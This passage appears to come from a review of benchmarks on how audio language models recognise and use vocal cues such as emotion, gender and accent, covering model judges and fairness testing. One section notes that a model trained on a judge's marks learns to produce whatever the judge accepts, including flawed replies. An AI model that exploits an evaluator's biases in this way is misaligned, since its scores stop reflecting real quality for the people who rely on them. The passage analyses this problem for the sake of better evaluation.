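Wang and colleagues also changed 27 questions so that they named the wrong emotion, for example by asking why an angry speaker was happy. GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 17 of them (63%, with a margin of error of about 18 points). A cascade could also reject some of these premises, because a transcript full of complaints does not read as happy. Running one on the same 27 questions would have shown how much GPT-4o's result depended on the voice.

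StepFun's *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) introduces StepEval-Audio-Paralinguistic, which has 50 clips for each of 11 tasks. It is mainly a recognition test, because its questions require the model to identify or describe something, but its format resembles a conversation. For most tasks, a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice asks a question before or after the original clip, and the model answers aloud. A speech recogniser transcribes the answer and a language model grades it.

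StepFun's model, Step-Audio 2, averaged 83.1%, while the other four models averaged between 36.9% and 49.6%. Its largest leads over the next-best model, 48 points each, were in describing a voice's timbre and identifying a recording's setting. On gender, it scored 100%, Kimi-Audio 94% and GPT-4o Audio 18%. On emotion, it scored 86% and GPT-4o Audio 82%, a difference too small to be conclusive with 50 clips. StepFun had trained its model to write descriptions of speech covering 11 paralinguistic and environmental aspects, which may have prepared it unusually well for this test.

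### Does recognition predict use?

*WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the same five models on naming attributes and on using them in conversation. In the recognition part, the model answers direct questions about ten attributes, including the speaker's emotion, gender, age and accent. In the dialogue part, the model has to respond to the user's voice without the user mentioning it. Gemini 3 Pro scores the content and speaking style of each reply separately, from 0 to 10.

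| Model | Emotion | Gender | Age | Accent | All ten attributes | Reply style, single turn | Dialogue average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 75.4% | 68.0% | 67.7% | 20.7% | 57.4% | 3.50 | 2.55 |
| Kimi-Audio | 77.3% | 44.5% | 53.7% | 11.0% | 52.8% | 3.21 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 92.9% | 21.0% | 64.3% | 37.5% | 49.6% | 3.17 | 2.78 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 85.9% | 61.5% | 20.3% | 15.7% | 48.7% | 2.96 | 2.78 |
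| MiMo-Audio | 77.3% | 20.0% | 53.0% | 27.0% | 41.0% | 2.47 | 2.59 |

The evidence that recognition predicts use is mixed. The models rank in the same order on overall recognition and on the style of single-turn replies. But Step-Audio 2 mini, the best at overall recognition, has the lowest dialogue average, which also counts the content of replies and longer conversations. Apart from ties, the dialogue average ranks the models in the same order as emotion recognition does.

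With only five models, a recognition column and a dialogue column can easily rank them in the same order by chance. WavBench has 11 recognition columns (ten attributes and their average) and five dialogue columns, which makes 55 pairs. Five models can rank in 120 orders, so if the two abilities were unrelated, roughly one such table in three would contain an exact match. The dialogue averages also differ by only 0.23 on a ten-point scale. WavBench therefore cannot settle whether better recognition leads to better replies. It does show that models can score high on recognition and still reply poorly, since every model recognised at least 75% of the emotions and none averaged above 2.8 in dialogue.

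*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) gives a clearer answer by testing both abilities on the same clip. Each neutrally worded sentence is synthesised in two emotions, and models choose between two spoken replies, one written to suit each emotion. Every model also has to name the emotion and, in a separate test, choose a reply after reading what the emotion is.

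On 19% of the items, Gemini 3 Pro passed both of these separate tests but still chose the wrong reply. That was 26% of the items on which it passed both, so it must have passed both on about 73% of all items, and passed both and chosen the right reply on about 54%. A model that made no use of the emotion it could name would choose wrongly half the time, so Gemini 3 Pro's recognition carried over only partly to its choice of reply. DeSTA2.5-Audio chose wrongly on 51% of the items on which it passed both tests, about the same as guessing.

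People also found the choice difficult, with a median accuracy of 63% among eight listeners. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about the same (65.3%) when the prompt drew attention to emotion and tone, but 55.2% without that hint. Miller and colleagues also built conversations in which the user becomes frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply depends on which event caused the frustration. The median listener scored 90% on these, while no model exceeded 54.5%.

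In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, misread voice cues accounted for 43.3% of the errors in dialogues where the model had to adapt to the speaker. Perfect recognition could therefore remove at most that share. The other errors had different causes, such as an unsuitable choice of words or speaking style.

### When a model judges the voice

WavBench and SpeechParaling-Bench both use a Gemini model to judge how other models speak. This is much cheaper than hiring listeners, but it requires a judge that can distinguish a suitable voice from an unsuitable one.

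*ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 5,175 pairs of recordings covering speaking style, speaking rate, emphasis, age and gender. The judge hears two clips and decides which one better fits a description, such as an elderly speaker, or declares a tie. The five models averaged 47.2% and human listeners 79.2%.

| Judge | Gender, one clip fits better | Gender, tie | Age, one clip fits better | Age, tie | All five criteria |
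|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 86.0% | 75.3% | 66.7% | 38.7% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9% | 43.4% | 77.5% | 35.5% | 61.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.7% | 50.4% | 26.3% | 28.7% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 65.3% | 13.2% | 61.0% | 8.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 39.9% | 54.9% | 38.0% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| SpeechJudge | 58.2% | 1.6% | 47.7% | 3.9% | 33.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people on gender when one clip was the better fit, and fell short almost entirely on ties, where it picked a winner anyway. SpeechJudge, a model trained to compare how natural speech sounds, almost never declared a tie. It also favoured the second clip, and its accuracy varied by an average of 29.4 points depending on whether the right answer came first or second. The human figures come from only 50 pairs per criterion, so small differences from them mean little.

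Differences in wording also lower the models' accuracy. On speaking style, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% when both clips had the same words but 36.6% when the words differed, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Listeners scored about 86% with the same words and 85% with different words. The different-words condition matters more for judging conversations, since two models rarely reply with the same words.

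*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can be an unreliable judge of single clips and still rank whole systems well. GPT-4o Audio correctly picked the faster of two clips 46.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for people. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined votes on content, speaking style and sound quality ranked 13 voice systems much as people did, with a correlation of 0.91.

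Averaging makes this possible. A judge that is right on 60% of independent comparisons will pick the better of two systems in about 97% of contests with 100 comparisons each. The human preferences also covered content and sound quality, so a judge that heard tone poorly could still rank the systems well.

Averaging does not remove errors that consistently favour one system. Suppose a system uses a suitable voice in a share *r* of its replies, and the judge accepts suitable replies with probability *s* and unsuitable ones with probability *f*. The reported score is

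*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

If *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.4, two systems whose replies are suitable 70% and 50% of the time score 68% and 60%. The judge's errors shrink the gap from 20 points to 8, but the order stays the same. Suppose the weaker system talks more and the judge is more lenient with long replies, which raises *s* to 0.9 and *f* to 0.6 for that system. Its score rises to 75%, above the better system's 68%. Manakul and colleagues found a preference for longer replies in every model they tested, although they measured it on the content of the replies.

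A benchmark builder can correct for such errors by having people check a sample of each system's replies to estimate *s* and *f* for that system. The builder can then calculate *r* as (score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The correction matters even more when a developer uses the judge's marks as a training signal, because the model then learns to produce whatever the judge accepts, including replies the judge should have rejected.

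### When the voice should change nothing

If a man and a woman with the same job and experience ask a voice assistant what salary to request, it should give both the same figure. Fairness tests therefore reverse the usual aim, which is for the model to adapt its response to the speaker's voice. They keep the words the same, change the voice, and check that the advice stays the same.

Benchmarks that test how models use these attributes can reward the opposite behaviour. SD-Eval gives replies more credit when they take the speaker's accent into account, and ParaS2SBench includes gender as one of its cues. Adapting to such cues can be harmless or helpful, such as giving a price in pounds to a speaker who sounds Scottish, but it can also be stereotyping, such as assuming that a speaker with a foreign accent needs simpler explanations. A single score for suitability does not separate the two.

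A model can also treat speakers unequally without recognising the trait. StepFun's figures for Chinese speech recognition are an example. The table shows the percentage of characters each system got wrong.

| Recordings | GPT-4o Transcribe | Kimi-Audio | Qwen-Omni | Step-Audio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general Chinese test sets | 14.1% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Guangxi accent | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
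| Anhui accent | 50.6% | 22.2% | 18.7% | 10.6% |
| Shanxi accent | 55.0% | 34.7% | 26.0% | 12.4% |

Error rates for speakers with a Shanxi accent were four to nine times the general average, while those for speakers with a Guangxi accent were about average or lower. The recordings may explain some of the difference, because the accented clips are StepFun's own and may differ in topic or sound quality. Still, an assistant that mishears a third of what someone says will often give a worse answer, even if it doesn't identify their accent.

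A tester can check whether a model changes its advice because of a perceived trait by asking the same questions in different voices and comparing the answers. The comparison needs a baseline, because a model may also answer differently when it is given the same clip twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the salary advice differs between a male and a female voice on 60 of 500 questions, and between two runs with the same voice on 40. Most of the 60 differences could then be random. But if the female voice gets the lower figure in 45 of those 60 cases, that is far more than the 30 expected by chance. Testing several voices for each gender would show whether the effect depends on gender or on one speaker.

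A recognition score cannot replace this test. A model that recognises gender 98% of the time may or may not treat men and women differently, and a low score does not rule out different treatment. The model may refuse to name a trait that still influences its answers, or, as the probing experiments found, it may carry information about the voice that is missing from its answers to direct questions.

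Recognition scores are more informative when a product deliberately acts on the trait, but overall accuracy can hide the harm from errors. Suppose a service restricts its answers for children, and 50 of its 1,000 callers are children. Its model correctly identifies 45 of them but also mistakes 38 of the 950 adults for children. The model is 95.7% accurate, yet nearly half of the 83 callers who get restricted answers are adults. If most of those 38 adults are women with high voices, the service unintentionally treats women worse than men.
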